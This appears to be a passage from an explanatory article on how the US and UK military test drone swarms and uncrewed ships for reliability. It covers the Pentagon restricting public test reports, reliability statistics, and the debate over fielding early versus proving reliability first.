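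Outsiders now find it harder to judge a fleet's reliability because, by August 2026, the office had moved its public reports, including ones that had been available for years, behind a login that requires a Defense Department card. An official said that adversaries could use AI to build a detailed picture of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that publication helps ensure serious faults get fixed. The official's worry is reasonable for details such as which frequencies jam a drone, but it is a weaker reason to hide how many missions a fleet completed. The law also requires the office to publish its annual reports.

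### What the 2026 trials published

Neither the American nor the British swarm trial has published the figures a buyer would need. The Pentagon's Orchestrator contest assessed whether operators could task, manage and understand many kinds of vehicle, according to Newsroom America, but its results are still to come.

Dstl reported that the British trials let the Army judge whether the swarm could complete representative battlefield tasks, and that soldiers now operate it themselves. That is good practice because the soldiers didn't develop it. But Dstl didn't publish how many tasks the swarm completed, how often drones failed or how often soldiers had to step in. Even a perfect record would leave the failure rate uncertain. On an illustrative schedule of two group flights a day, five days a week, for eight weeks, the eight drones would have made 80 flights. If none had a shared failure, the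 true rate of such failures could still be 3.7%.

The US Navy's trial of larger uncrewed ships has a clearer target. The Navy asked for vessels that can travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, and seven companies took theirs to sea in the summer of 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026). Companies that complete the demonstrations, which are due to end in December, receive $15 million each and can compete for production. Travelling that distance at 25 knots takes 100 hours. If a ship does so without a failure, the Navy can be 95% confident only that it averages at least 33 hours between failures, and a ship averaging 33 hours would break down about three times on the same trip.

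### Field early or prove it first

Hegseth argued for speed in November 2025, saying "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Military Times. Acquisition risk is the chance of buying equipment that doesn't work, and operational risk is the danger to troops who have to fight without new equipment. A drone that works 80% of the time may be much better than no drone. After five years of testing, the military may also approve a drone that the enemy learned to jam in the second year.

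Josh Richards adds in *Prototype Warfare* that a test can show only whether a ship meets its specification, which may be wrong. Repeatedly operating prototypes alongside destroyers and Marines would show how commanders can use them when communications get worse, and which of the Navy's assumptions hold. A test range is unlikely to reveal all of that. People who hold this view usually cite the war in Ukraine, from which Dstl also concluded that forces must adapt quickly.

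People who want proof of reliability before fielding worry about who could be hurt while the military learns. Soldiers near a faulty drone and civilians under it didn't choose to take part in an experiment. The Navy's drone-boat accidents show that even tests can put people in danger. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) argues that rigorous testing matters more than ever as AI increases the pace and scale of war.

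The number of machines in a fleet can grow much faster than the evidence that they are reliable, and the machines can share the same flaw. In September 2026, the Utah firm Vector finished fourth among the long-range strike finalists in one phase of a Pentagon drone contest and so won an award to build 5,000 drones, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. A design flaw that the contest didn't expose could be present in all 5,000. The Pentagon also sent more than 24,000 counter-drone systems to US Central Command in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, and plans to extend its deliveries of uncrewed systems to other commands.

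The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Richards argues for experiments at sea, not for sending untested ships into combat, and few people on the other side would withhold an unarmed drone until it had flown 3,000 sorties without a failure. They disagree about how many machines to field before the test results are in, and for which tasks.

The Pentagon's guidebook offers a compromise called task-based certification, which works like a pilot's training. The example fleet might first get approval to watch roads by day over friendly territory, with 20 drones and a good link. After a few hundred missions it could add night flights, then jamming, then the full 100 drones. Each stage would provide evidence for the next, and a fault at any stage would affect only a task the fleet already performed. For an unarmed fleet this seems clearly better than either extreme. It suits armed drones less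 well because a wrong strike can't be undone, so the military should prove that the limits on force hold before the first mission.

Early fielding needs independent testers as much as the slower approach does. Someone has to record failures, distinguish them from the effects of enemy action, and tell commanders when to stop. The unit using the drones is busy fighting, and the manufacturer has a stake in the results because it wants the next order. The Pentagon has cut its test office while speeding up deliveries, which makes it harder to learn from the machines it is fielding early.
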